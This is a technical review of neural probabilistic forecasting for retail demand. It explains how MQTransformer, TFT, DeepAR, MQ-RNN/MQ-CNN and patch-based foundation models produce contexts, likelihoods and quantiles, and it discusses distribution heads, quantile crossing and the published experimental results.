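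Zhao, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *TAT*, found a sharper version of this on newer data from a large online retailer. They compared MQTransformer and MQ-CNN on two yearly sales events in two regions. For the event three weeks ahead, MQTransformer's P90 loss was 42% lower in one region and 28% lower in the other. For the event 23 weeks ahead, the two models were within about 1% of each other. The nearer event had last occurred about 49 weeks before the forecast date, and the later one about 29 weeks before. But these were different events, and a retailer knows more about its promotions three weeks ahead than 23 weeks ahead, so the age of the history may not fully explain the difference in results.

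Results for the weeks after a peak fit the argument less well. Eisenach and colleagues expected a model that cannot match weeks properly to keep forecasting high demand after a peak, but MQTransformer improved least in those weeks. *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition* (2024) examined the same problem on public tourism data. Filtering peaks out of the series before encoding reduced the P50 loss after peaks by 17% for MQ-CNN and by 10% for MQTransformer. Attention selects among the encoder's states but doesn't remove the peak's effect from the states just after it.

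It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the bottleneck. Even the version without decoder self-attention differs from MQ-CNN in both its horizon-specific attention and its learned event encodings, and no model in the comparison has only one of these. Better encodings could help MQ-CNN too. The encoder also had only 32 numbers to summarise the time-varying history for 52 horizons. A baseline with a wider state would have shown whether the problem was the size of the state or the lack of a way to select relevant weeks.

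The six convolutional layers in MQ-CNN's encoder had gaps of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks, which cover 64 weeks if each layer combines two inputs. The encoder's reach was probably not the problem, because its last state could already draw on the same week of the previous year.

The evaluation is limited because the data are private, the losses are relative, and the accuracy table has no margins of error. Eisenach and colleagues also had only four years of history, too little to set aside data for tuning, so they trained every model for 100 epochs with preset hyperparameters. They did tune on a public grocery dataset, where MQTransformer also beat MQ-CNN, by 5% at P50 and 11% at P90.

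Zhao and colleagues test the matching step more cleanly. Their model, TAT, also compares past demand with the events of the same past weeks inside the encoder, before forecasting begins. When they removed this event-based attention from both encoder and decoder but kept the ordinary self-attention, the P90 loss at the nearer sales event rose by about 40% and the P50 loss by about 15%, while overall accuracy stayed close to the full model's. The benefit again appears at rare events, but this experiment tests the use of event information rather than the number of contexts in the decoder.

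### Does the Temporal Fusion Transformer use a single context?

The equations that Lim and colleagues published for the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) do not support Eisenach and colleagues' objection that the model "still produces a single context for all horizons".

At each time step, TFT uses a variable selection network to weight every input variable, so the model can largely ignore uninformative ones. An LSTM encoder then processes the past steps, and an LSTM decoder, which starts from the encoder's final state, processes the known-future inputs. Together they produce one feature vector for each position, from the oldest past step to the furthest horizon. TFT adds static information to each vector and then applies self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the same set of positions. A final layer converts the result at each future position into quantiles.

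For a forecast created at time t, the output of the attention layer at horizon k is

β(t, k) = Σ_n α(t, n, k) θ̃(t, n),

where θ̃(t, n) is the value at position n and α(t, n, k) is its weight. The weight depends on k. Each horizon has its own query, its own weights and its own context, which is what MQTransformer's horizon-specific attention also provides. A mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so horizon 10 can draw on the whole look-back and on horizons 1 to 9, but not on horizon 11. Lim and colleagues even plotted the average weights separately for horizons 5, 10, 15 and 20.

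The criticism fits TFT's recurrent layer, whose decoder receives the past only through the encoder's final state, as in any basic sequence-to-sequence model. But attention provides a second route that avoids this bottleneck. TFT also has a gated connection that bypasses the attention layer, so a trained model could in principle make little use of attention and rely mostly on the single context, even though the architecture does not require it.

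Lim and colleagues tested the attention layer by replacing its weights with a trainable matrix that stayed the same for every series and date. Either this change or removing the LSTM layer increased the P90 loss by more than 6% on average, and by more than 20% on some datasets. On electricity data, where daily seasonality dominates, attention mattered more than the LSTM layer. The test measures the value of adapting the weights to each series and date. It does not measure the value of separate contexts, because the replacement matrix still had a different row of weights for each horizon.

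Zhao and colleagues instead attribute TFT's weakness to merging all the inputs and applying general self-attention to the mixture, which they consider too unspecific to capture what happens around sales events. In their tests, TFT outperformed MQ-CNN at the sales event three weeks ahead, but its overall P50 loss in one region was 42% higher.

Attention also can't retrieve data outside the look-back window. Lim and colleagues gave TFT the last 90 days of grocery sales to forecast the next 30, so it couldn't use sales from a year earlier, the example Arik and Pfister give.

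### Contexts in patch-based transformers

Most pretrained forecasters from 2025 and 2026 divide a series into patches (blocks of consecutive time steps) and convert each patch into one vector, called a token. In causal models, such as the decoder-only model in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), each token draws on all earlier patches through self-attention, so distant history is as directly available as recent history, up to the maximum context length. These models differ in how many future steps share one output vector.

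Some models give every future patch its own token. *Timestral* (2026), a family of forecasters from Mistral, uses patches of 32 steps and adds one prediction token per forecast patch. The prediction tokens start as the same learned vector and differ only in their position in time. Each one computes its own attention weights over the past, so each future patch has its own context. Known-future inputs also have tokens at the future positions, and the prediction tokens receive information from them in every fourth block of the network. Later attention layers can then use a planned promotion to select relevant history, much as MQTransformer does with r_{t+k}. PatchTST-FM, the model in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, likewise computes a separate vector for each future patch and converts it into 99 quantiles per time step.

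Other models forecast many future steps from one vector. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes how Google's TimesFM-2.5 generates the next h points from a single output token. Because h can be larger than the input patch, a long forecast needs fewer rounds. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) explains that Chronos-Bolt maps its decoder's final state to quantiles for 64 future steps at once. TimesFM-3 reads patches of 32 points and outputs patches of 64, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026).

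The retailer's 52-week forecast fits inside a single 64-step output, so next week and a holiday eleven months away again depend on the same context vector. Timestral would use two vectors for the same forecast. The sharing matters less with hourly data, since a month of 744 hours takes 12 outputs of 64 steps, or 24 of Timestral's patches.

The new bottleneck is much wider than the old one. TimesFM-3's internal vectors have 1,280 entries and those of the largest Timestral model have 768, compared with 30 in the electricity price model of Wen and colleagues. Either size is enough to hold 52 independent patterns. Attention with many heads and layers can also collect information from several past periods into one vector. But the vector has no separate query for each week. If a discount falls in week 5 and a holiday in week 30, one token has to gather the history relevant to both. The token also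 needs information about the events, and Chronos-Bolt takes only the series itself as input. *CITRAS-FM* (2026) provides this information by including the known inputs of the next patch among the keys and values, so the token that produces the forecast can use the events in that patch.

Patching also makes the past coarser. Three years of weekly sales are 156 observations, which fit in five patches of 32. MQTransformer can give one promotion week three quarters of the weight, but attention over five patches can only weight whole blocks of more than seven months. The token for a block may still record the promotion, since it has far more entries than the block has weeks. The layers that create and process the token must then separate that week from the other 31.

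## How DeepAR predicts a parametric distribution step by step

DeepAR uses the same recurrent network as encoder and decoder. The network runs through the observed weeks and continues into the future, and at every step it outputs the parameters of a distribution for one value.

### One step of the network

For week t, the network computes a new state from the old state, the previous week's sales and the known inputs for week t:

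h_t = LSTM(h_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, x_t).

Sales enter one week late because h_t is used to predict y_t. The inputs x_t include calendar features, the age of the product and a learned vector for its category. Every input other than sales must be available in advance. AWS's *How the DeepAR Algorithm Works*, the documentation for Amazon's hosted version, states this restriction. A recursive model can use its own draws in place of future sales, but it doesn't generate values for other inputs, such as future shop visits.

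Two small linear layers then turn the state into parameters. For real-valued data, Salinas and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution with

μ = w_μ · h_t + b_μ and σ = softplus(w_σ · h_t + b_σ),

where softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a) keeps the standard deviation positive. The density of an outcome y is

p(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

For counts they use the negative binomial, with a mean μ and a shape parameter α that both pass through softplus:

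P(y) = Γ(y + 1/α) / (Γ(y + 1) · Γ(1/α)) · (1 / (1 + αμ))^{1/α} · (αμ / (1 + αμ))^y.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The variance is μ + αμ². As α approaches zero, the distribution approaches the Poisson, whose variance equals its mean. A larger α gives a longer upper tail and more weeks without sales.

Suppose the two linear layers output 3.98 and −0.43 for next week. Softplus turns these into μ = 4.0 and α = 0.5, so the variance is 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12, three times that of a Poisson with the same mean. The formula gives these probabilities:

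| Units sold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Cumulative | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The P50 is 3 units and the P90 is 9. To draw a value, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the first column whose cumulative probability reaches that number. If the random number is 0.70, the draw is 5 units.

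### Training on observed sales

Training adjusts the weights to maximise the log-likelihood of the observed sales, summed over all series i and all steps t of the training windows:

Σ_i Σ_t log p(y_{i,t} | h_{i,t}).

If the product in the example actually sold 2 units, that week adds log 0.148 = −1.9 to the sum. If it sold 15 units, which had a probability of 0.004, the week adds log 0.004 = −5.5. The gradient then pushes the network towards a higher mean or a longer tail in similar situations.

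During training, the network receives the observed y_{t−1} at every step. The states contain no randomness, so a single pass over the window gives the exact likelihood. When forecasting, the network instead receives samples from its own predicted distribution, and this mismatch with training could matter more as the horizon grows.

Each training window is cut from a random place in a series and consists of a context range followed by a prediction range. Because the encoder and decoder share weights, Salinas and colleagues can score the predictions in both ranges. Some windows start before a product's launch, with zeros in the missing weeks, so the network also learns to forecast products with almost no history.

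### Forecasting by drawing sample paths

To forecast 52 weeks from week T, DeepAR proceeds as follows:

1. It runs through the observed context range, which produces the state h_T.
2. It updates the state with y_T and the known inputs for week T + 1, and computes the distribution for that week.
3. It draws a value from this distribution and uses it as if the retailer had observed it.
4. It repeats the last two steps until week T + 52. The 52 draws form one sample path.

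Every path starts from the same h_T, and the paths separate because their draws differ. In the example, a path with a draw of 5 units for next week may get a higher mean for the week after than a path with a draw of zero. The spread of the paths in week T + 30 approximates the distribution for that week, which the network never outputs directly.

Salinas and colleagues used 200 sample paths, so the P90 for a week is roughly the 180th lowest of that week's 200 values. The P99 is much less certain because only about two paths lie above it. AWS's *DeepAR Hyperparameters* warns that scoring high quantiles may take more samples than the default of 100.

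Amazon's hosted version of DeepAR eases the single-state bottleneck for yearly seasonality by adding lagged sales to the inputs. With daily data, the lags are one, two, three and four weeks, and one year. For any date up to a year ahead, the year-old value is a real observation, so it enters the forecast without passing through h_T.

In *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020) found that DeepAR's accuracy changed erratically with the lags they supplied. They suspected that its recurrent network poorly retains information from distant time steps.

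### Products that sell at very different rates

One network has to serve a product that sells two units a week and another that sells five thousand. Without help, it would have to learn to shrink large inputs to a manageable range and then to enlarge its outputs again. DeepAR does both with a fixed rule. It computes a scale for each series,

ν_i = 1 + the average of y_i over the context range,

and divides the sales inputs by ν_i. It can't fit a negative binomial to the divided sales, because these are no longer whole numbers, so it rescales the parameters instead:

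μ = ν_i · softplus(o_μ) and α = softplus(o_α) / √ν_i,

where o_μ and o_α are the outputs of the two linear layers.

The example above omitted scaling, which is equivalent to setting ν = 1. With ν = 100 and the same network outputs, μ is 400 and α is 0.05. The standard deviation is then about 92 units, or 23% of the mean, compared with 87% for the small product. The scaling rule therefore assumes by default that large sellers are relatively more predictable, and the network has to change o_α for a large seller that is less predictable than this.

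Most Amazon products sell slowly and a few sell in very large numbers, so if training picked series uniformly, it would rarely reach the large sellers and would fit them badly. DeepAR instead picks each series with a probability proportional to ν_i, so a series with ν = 100 supplies a hundred times as many training windows as one with ν = 1.

### DeepAR's published results

Salinas and colleagues tested DeepAR on five datasets: monthly sales of 1,046 car parts, hourly electricity use, hourly road traffic, and two sets of weekly Amazon sales, the larger covering 534,884 products. For electricity and traffic, DeepAR's point forecasts had lower errors than those of a matrix factorisation method. For the three sales datasets, they averaged P50 and P90 losses over several stretches of the forecast period and divided them by the losses of the strongest earlier method.

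| | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| DeepAR, car parts | 0.94 |
| DeepAR, smaller Amazon set | 0.77 |
| DeepAR, larger Amazon set | 0.85 |
| Gaussian variant, smaller Amazon set | 1.21 |
| Negative binomial without scaling, smaller Amazon set | 1.17 |

The gain on the car-parts data is small. On the smaller Amazon set, DeepAR's loss was 23% lower than the best earlier method's, but both variants of the same recurrent network did worse than that method, so the recurrent network alone was clearly not enough to beat it.

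These figures don't show how much the likelihood, scaling and sampling each contributed. The Gaussian variant differs from DeepAR in its likelihood and the unscaled variant in its scaling, but both also use uniform sampling of training windows, which DeepAR does not. A negative binomial model with scaling and uniform sampling would have separated the effects.

Jung and colleagues provide a partial check in a different setting, forecasting the daily sales of 6,032 online shops seven days ahead. They averaged normalised quantile losses at P10 and P90 over many configurations of DeepAR. The loss was 0.140 with the usual scaling and 0.162 without it. It was 0.140 for the Gaussian and 0.138 for the negative binomial, a gap well inside the variation between configurations, so the choice of distribution hardly mattered. But they had removed every shop with a day of no sales in roughly the last 21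 months, and a shop's daily total is far larger than one product's weekly sales. The choice should matter more for slow-selling products, because a Gaussian can be a fair approximation when counts are large.

### What a wrong distribution family does

Maximum likelihood selects the best-fitting member of the chosen family, even if that fit is poor. For example, if a spare part sells nothing in 85% of weeks and 20 units in the other 15%, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 7.1. It gives negative sales a probability of one in three. Its P50 is 3 units, although the true median is zero. Its P99 is 19.6 units, which demand exceeds in 15% of weeks instead of 1%.

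More data would not correct any of this. The error also spreads to later steps, because DeepAR is recursive and would feed values drawn from this Gaussian, such as −4 or 7.3, back in as inputs, though no week in training had such sales. A negative binomial rules out negative and fractional sales, but it has a single peak and can't represent a part that sells either nothing or about 20.

Users can choose a different distribution family by changing only the output head and the likelihood. *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues, 2019) describes an Amazon forecasting library in which distributions such as the gamma, Student's t and mixtures are interchangeable. AWS (2020) brought its DeepAR+ service closer to quantile models by adding a piecewise-linear likelihood that makes no parametric assumptions.

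### Student's t and mixtures for heavy tails

Student's t resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails, controlled by an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom. It gives extreme values more probability, so a single extreme week distorts the fitted centre and spread less. Amazon uses it by default in its hosted DeepAR and recommends it for bursty data. *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) compared it with the Gaussian in Bayesian neural networks on two real-world datasets. Student's t consistently gave lower CRPS and absolute error, while the Gaussian sometimes gave lower squared error.

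A mixture adds several distributions together with learned weights, which allows skew and more than one peak. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025), in *This Time is Different*, used 24 Student's t components in Toto, a pretrained forecaster from the monitoring company Datadog:

p(y) = Σ_k π_k · T(y | μ_k, τ_k, ν_k),

where T is the Student's t density, π_k is a component's weight, τ_k its scale and ν_k its degrees of freedom. This improved both point and probabilistic accuracy over a single Student's t. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), which introduced the first Moirai model, mixed four families instead: Student's t as a robust general choice, a negative binomial for counts, a log-normal for right-skewed data and a narrow Gaussian for confident predictions.

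The exact choice of distribution seems to matter less than whether it is flexible. On stock returns, *DELPHYNE* (2025) found that a Student's t mixture performed about as well as Moirai's mixture of four families, and that a single distribution did worse than either. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026), also on financial returns, tested Gaussian mixtures with two, four, six and eight components on one network, and their CRPS differed by less than the variation between training runs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several heads on the same pretrained forecasters and found that Student's t and mixture heads had very similar calibration.

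Mixtures are harder to train. Cohen and colleagues first tried Gaussian components, which became numerically unstable on data with extreme outliers. They switched to Student's t components but still added a second loss on the predicted mean to keep the mixture from degenerating. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that in larger models the mixture again became unstable at large activations and diverged when predictions approached zero. Toto 2.0 outputs nine quantiles instead.

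### Distributions for products that often sell nothing

Demand with many zeros is called intermittent. A zero-inflated negative binomial adds an extra probability of zero to the zeros that the negative binomial already produces. *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE* (2023) used it for both TiDE, a feed-forward direct forecaster, and DeepAR on the Walmart sales data of the M5 forecasting competition. A hurdle model separates the two questions completely. In *Switch-Hurdle* (2026), a recursive decoder outputs the probability p of any sale, along with a negative binomial for the size of the sale:

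P(0) = 1 − p, and P(y) = p · P_NB(y) / (1 − P_NB(0)) for y > 0.

For the spare part above, p would be 0.15 and the negative binomial would centre near 20.

The Tweedie distribution reaches a similar shape by another route. It describes a total made up of a random number of orders, where the number is Poisson and the size of each order follows a gamma distribution. No orders means no sales, so there is a lump of probability at zero and a long tail above it. With mean μ, dispersion φ and a power ρ between 1 and 2, the variance is φμ^ρ and

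P(0) = exp(−μ^{2−ρ} / (φ(2 − ρ))).

The Tweedie's third parameter, ρ, allows its probability of zero to vary even when the mean and variance are fixed, which the negative binomial doesn't allow. If demand has a mean of 3 and a variance of 15, the negative binomial's probability of zero is 30%. The Tweedie's is 30% when ρ is 1.5 and 47% when ρ is 1.2.

Some M5 entrants trained models, including a version of DeepAR, with a "Tweedie loss". Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, show that this loss severely simplifies the full Tweedie density. It fixes φ at 1 and drops a factor that depends on y, which removes the second peak, shortens the tail and leaves only a point forecast. Their own model, a Gaussian process fitted separately to each series, became less accurate when they replaced the full density with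 this approximation.

### Three output heads on the same networks

*Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) compares a negative binomial, a hurdle model and a full Tweedie as output heads on neural networks. The hurdle model shifts the negative binomial up by one so that the distribution covers only positive sales. The comparison uses more than 40,000 series from five datasets: daily sales at Walmart (M5) and at an online shop (UCI), and monthly figures for vehicles (Auto), car parts (Carparts) and Royal Air Force spare parts (RAF).

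The detailed comparison of heads used TiDE and DLinear, a network of linear layers. Both output the parameters for all horizons at once, so recursion does not affect the result. The researchers trained each combination ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the change in scaled quantile loss at the 99th percentile when another head replaces the negative binomial. Negative numbers are improvements.

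| | M5 | UCI | Auto | Carparts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiDE, hurdle | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| TiDE, Tweedie | −0.13 | −0.97 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| DLinear, hurdle | −0.09 | +0.92 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| DLinear, Tweedie | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.19 |

The columns have different scales. A simple forecast that repeats each series' historical 99th percentile scored about 1.2 on M5 and 7.1 on UCI, so the large UCI numbers are less extreme than they look.

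The Tweedie beat the negative binomial in all ten comparisons. The hurdle head helped on TiDE but mostly not on DLinear, so its value depends on the network. The Tweedie's advantage disappears at lower quantiles. At the median, no head changed the loss by more than 0.05. Results at the 90th percentile were mixed. On UCI, the Tweedie raised the loss by 0.13 with TiDE and lowered it by 0.15 with DLinear. Switching to the Tweedie would probably help a retailer who stocks critical spare parts to the P99, but it would bring no dependable gain to one who orders to the P50 and P90. For anything below the 99th percentile, the study recommends choosing the head by cross-validation.

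Part of the Tweedie's advantage may come from scaling rather than from its shape. The Tweedie is continuous above zero, so the researchers could divide the sales by a scale factor and multiply the draws by the same factor afterwards. For the negative binomial and the hurdle head, they had to rescale the parameters, as DeepAR does. An appendix to the study shows that this produces a different variance from rescaling the draws.

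The study also ran DeepAR with all three heads. With the negative binomial head, DeepAR's average loss matched TiDE's on M5, was lower on Auto and was higher on the other three datasets. With the Tweedie head, its loss was clearly higher than TiDE's on M5 and UCI. But DeepAR's quantiles came from 200 sample paths and TiDE's from 10,000 draws, which puts DeepAR at a disadvantage at the 99th percentile, where the heads differ most.

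## How MQ-RNN and MQ-CNN predict quantiles for all horizons at once

MQ-RNN produces its whole forecast in a single pass through the network, without drawing sample paths. The forecast consists of 156 quantiles, three for each of the next 52 weeks.

### From the encoder state to a table of quantiles

The encoder condenses the history into the state h_t. It is an LSTM in MQ-RNN and a stack of dilated convolutions in MQ-CNN, and the models are otherwise the same.

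The decoder consists of two feed-forward networks, which Wen and colleagues call global and local. The global network, m_G, runs once per forecast and computes a context c_{t+k} for each of the K horizons and a shared context c_a. The local network, m_L, then runs once for each horizon and outputs all Q quantiles for that date:

(ŷ^(q_1)_{t+k}, …, ŷ^(q_Q)_{t+k}) = m_L(c_{t+k}, c_a, x^(f)_{t+k}),

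where x^(f)_{t+k} holds the known inputs for the target week.

The local network uses the same weights at every horizon, so it depends on c_{t+k} to determine how far away the target week is. Wen and colleagues therefore consider the separate contexts essential, especially for matching seasons. The shared context made training more stable and the forecasts smoother, although it looks redundant beside the separate ones.

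Both networks receive known future events. The local network receives the events of the target week, so it can forecast a sharp spike in exactly the week of a promotion. The global network receives the whole calendar because an event can also change demand in the weeks before it. If customers put off buying a television until a sale in week 47, the forecast for week 46 should be lower. The local network doesn't receive week 47's events when it forecasts week 46, so that information has to reach it through the global network's contexts. Wen and colleagues observed such anticipation effects in practice.

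If there are no useful known-future inputs, or if the user doesn't want spiky forecasts, a simpler version omits the local network and has the global network output all the quantiles. Wen and colleagues also considered replacing the local network with a second LSTM run across the horizons. They decided this would require a lot of computation and be unnecessary, because the contexts already contain the information that would flow from one horizon to the next.

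The output is a table with K rows and Q columns. Training minimises the quantile loss summed over all its cells and all forecast creation times:

Σ_t Σ_k Σ_q L_q(y_{t+k}, ŷ^(q)_{t+k}).

Each outcome determines the losses for one row of the table. If the P10, P50 and P90 forecasts for a week are 40, 70 and 130 units and demand is 100, their losses are 0.1 × 60 = 6, 0.5 × 30 = 15 and 0.1 × 30 = 3, which add 24 to the total loss.

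Near the end of the training data, some of the 52 outcomes are not yet available. Wen and colleagues leave the rows for those outcomes out of the sum, so a forecast created eight weeks before the end still provides eight rows to learn from. *Chronos-2* (2026), a pretrained forecaster, averages the same kind of loss over all forecast steps and also leaves out missing values.

### When the P90 falls below the P50

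Each quantile has its own term in the loss, and nothing in the loss or the local network forces the P90 to be above the P50. The true quantiles are always in order, but a trained network only approximates them, so its predictions can be out of order. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. For example, if the network outputs a P50 of 62 units and a P90 of 58 for the same week, demand would have a 50% chance of staying below 62 and a 90% chance of staying below 58, which implies a probability of −40% for the range in between.

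The simplest repair is to sort the values, which makes the P50 58 and the P90 62. This lowers the combined loss of the two forecasts whatever demand turns out to be:

| Demand | Loss before sorting | Loss after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 14.8 | 13.2 |

Swapping lowers the total loss by 1.6 in every row, which is (0.9 − 0.5) × (62 − 58). For any crossed pair, the reduction is the difference between the two levels times the size of the crossing. Repeatedly swapping crossed neighbours sorts a longer list, and each swap lowers the total loss. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) proves this for any set of levels. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) had already shown that the sorted quantile curve, measured over all levels together, is never further from the true curve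 than the original was.

*A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) objects to sorting because the sorted values no longer minimise the original loss, and because the model had already produced impossible probabilities. The first objection matters little in practice, because sorting lowers that loss on every observation where quantiles cross. The second is more serious. In the example, the sorted forecast puts 40% of the probability between 58 and 62 units, and we have no reason to believe demand is that predictable. If crossing would persist even with unlimited data, Chernozhukov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has the wrong form and recommend a more flexible one.

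How often quantiles cross depends on how the model learns them. According to *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, crossing can affect more than 80% of observations when each quantile is fitted separately. MQ-RNN instead computes all its quantiles from the same contexts with one network. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports that learning several quantile levels together reduces crossing and improves accuracy, because the levels share information.

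Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, measured crossing in MQ-CNN on nine public datasets. They trained it on five quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99 and measured the share of neighbouring pairs of quantiles that crossed. This was 1.3% for hourly electricity use, 3.8% for the hourly series of the M4 forecasting competition and below 0.4% on six other datasets. It was 42% for road traffic, but training had evidently failed there, because the quantile loss was almost ten times that of the same network with a Gaussian output.

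When a network is properly trained, quantile crossing is usually rare enough for sorting to fix. *TabICLv2* (2026), a pretrained model for tabular data that outputs 999 quantiles, sorts them by default for this reason. The example code in Google Research's *timesfm* repository also turns on an option to fix crossing in TimesFM-2.5.

### Between and beyond the chosen levels

A fixed set of quantiles leaves gaps between the levels, which sorting does not fill. For the electricity competition, Wen and colleagues trained MQ-RNN on five levels (0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99) and filled in the other 94 percentiles by linear interpolation. This works well when the distribution is smooth, but badly for the spare part that sells nothing in 85% of weeks and 20 units in the other 15%. Its P50 is 0 and its P90 is 20, and a quantile model can output both, which the Gaussian could not. But interpolating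 between them gives a P70 of 10 units, when the true P70 is 0.

Quantiles beyond the outermost trained levels can't be interpolated. A retailer who trained a model on the P10, P50 and P90 and then wants the P99 for critical parts has to retrain it. Training took Park and colleagues 10 to 60 minutes per run on their public datasets, which are much smaller than a large retailer's data.

Training on the P99 from the start raises a different problem, because few observations are informative about it. Out of 1,000 comparable weeks, about 500 are above the P50, 100 above the P90 and only 10 above the P99. For a quantile estimated from n independent observations, the standard error is approximately

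√(q(1 − q) / n) / f(Q_q),

where f(Q_q) is the probability density at the true quantile. If demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 units, the standard error from 1,000 weeks is about 3 units at the P50, 9 at the P90 and 31 at the P99. A forecaster who knows that the distribution is exponential only has to estimate its mean, for which every week is informative, and the standard error at the P99 falls to about 15. This is the advantage of a parametric family in the tail, provided that the family is right. A network trained on many products has more data than this, but extreme weeks are just as small a share of it.

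### Output layers that rule out crossing

Park and colleagues change the output layer so that quantiles can't cross. Their incremental quantile function predicts the lowest quantile directly and then adds a non-negative increment for each higher one, so no quantile can fall below the one before it. If the P10 is 20 units and the increments are 35 and 60, the P50 is 55 and the P90 is 115.

Between these levels, the method interpolates along straight lines, so the P70 is 85. Beyond them, it assumes exponential tails. For a level α above the P90, the formula in this example is

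Q(α) = 55 + (1/β) · log(0.5 / (1 − α)),

with β chosen so that Q(0.9) is 115. This gives a P99 of about 201 units without retraining. The figure depends entirely on the assumed tail shape, though, so the method is parametric beyond the outermost levels. If demand has a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, 201 is too low.

The change had little effect on accuracy. Park and colleagues compared MQ-CNN with plain and incremental outputs at the same five quantile levels. The incremental version's average quantile loss was lower on four of the nine datasets and higher on five. Excluding the failed traffic runs, its loss ranged from 7% lower to 17% higher than the plain version's. Park and colleagues have since added their layer to the MQ-CNN implementation in GluonTS. For a retailer that orders only to the P50 and P90, the main benefit of the incremental output is consistency.

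Spline quantile functions go further and describe the whole curve from probability to demand. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* (2019) introduced them for recurrent forecasters. A piecewise-linear version has the form

Q(α) = a + Σ_s c_s · max(α − d_s, 0).

The network outputs the starting value a, the points d_s where the slope changes, and the size c_s of each change. The curve can't cross itself as long as its slope, the running total of the c_s, never becomes negative. Training minimises the CRPS of the whole curve, so there are no quantile levels to choose in advance.

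This flexibility caused trouble in MQ-CNN, whose average quantile loss on the electricity data was 0.379 with a spline and 0.055 with increments. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the movable points, which they found hard to optimise. But splines are not always hard to fit. When they used the same output layers with DeepAR on the same data, the loss was 0.054 with a spline and 0.048 with increments. Their MQ-CNN runs also used default settings that the GluonTS developers had optimised for the plain quantile output, which may have disadvantaged the spline.

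Park and colleagues also proposed a compromise that fixes the main quantile levels and learns both the splines between them and the shape of the tails. Compared with plain increments on MQ-CNN, it reduced the loss on traffic from 1.31 to 0.187 but more than tripled the loss on electricity. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) also uses splines for direct forecasting, predicting a full quantile function for each of several consecutive periods at once.

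Another group of models takes the quantile level as an input, so a user can ask for any level. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) describes one from 2017 whose constraints force the output to rise with the level. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) applies the idea to forecasting many steps ahead, using a type of network that also guarantees this property. Training can use a random level between 0 and 1 for each example, with the quantile loss for that level, so the model eventually learns the whole quantile curve.

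*Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) also uses random levels, in a recursive forecaster, but without the guarantee. The forecaster avoids crossing by drawing many values and computing the quantiles from the sample. For a single step, this is the same as sorting the quantile curve, which Chernozhukov and colleagues also define through random draws.

None of these repairs captures how demand in one week depends on demand in another. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends quantile functions to cover this dependence and also rules out quantile crossing.

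### The Amazon experiment

Wen and colleagues tested their models on about 60,000 Amazon products. They trained on data from 2012 to 2015 and made a 52-week forecast in each of the 52 weeks of 2016, so each product received 2,704 sets of P10, P50 and P90 forecasts. The inputs included past demand, promotions and product catalogue fields.

They compared MQ-RNN with versions of itself that lacked one or more of its features, and kept the other settings the same as far as they could:

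| Model | Output | Decoding | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ_RNN | Quantiles | Direct | Forking-sequences |
| ML_RNN | Log-Gaussian | Direct | Forking-sequences |
| MQ_RNN_cut | Quantiles | Direct | Series cut at random dates |
| Seq2SeqC | Log-Gaussian | Recursive | Series cut at random dates |

MQ_RNN was the most accurate of the four models at every horizon. Wen and colleagues published the losses as curves on rescaled axes, without margins of error, so the ranking of the models is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

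ML_RNN, which has a log-Gaussian output, differs from MQ_RNN only in its output and loss, so comparing the two models shows the combined effect of those changes. ML_RNN's forecasts were slightly too high, and its 80% interval, from the P10 to the P90, was on average almost twice as wide as MQ_RNN's. The two quantile models did especially well at the P90.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the log-Gaussian has the wrong shape for this data, particularly in the tails, which could widen its intervals. For example, if a product sells nothing in half of all weeks and 20 units in the other half, its true P10 and P90 are 0 and 20. The best-fitting normal distribution for log(demand + 1) has a mean and a standard deviation of about 1.52, which puts the P10 at −0.35 and the P90 at 31, making the interval more than 50% too wide. The experiment is therefore evidence against one distribution family on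 one dataset. Wen and colleagues did not test a negative binomial, which might have done better.

MQ_RNN_cut differs from MQ-RNN only in being trained without forking-sequences. In each pass, it learned from one forecast creation time per series, chosen at random each time so that it could eventually use all the data. Its training loss fluctuated more than MQ-RNN's and stopped improving early, and its forecasts were less accurate.

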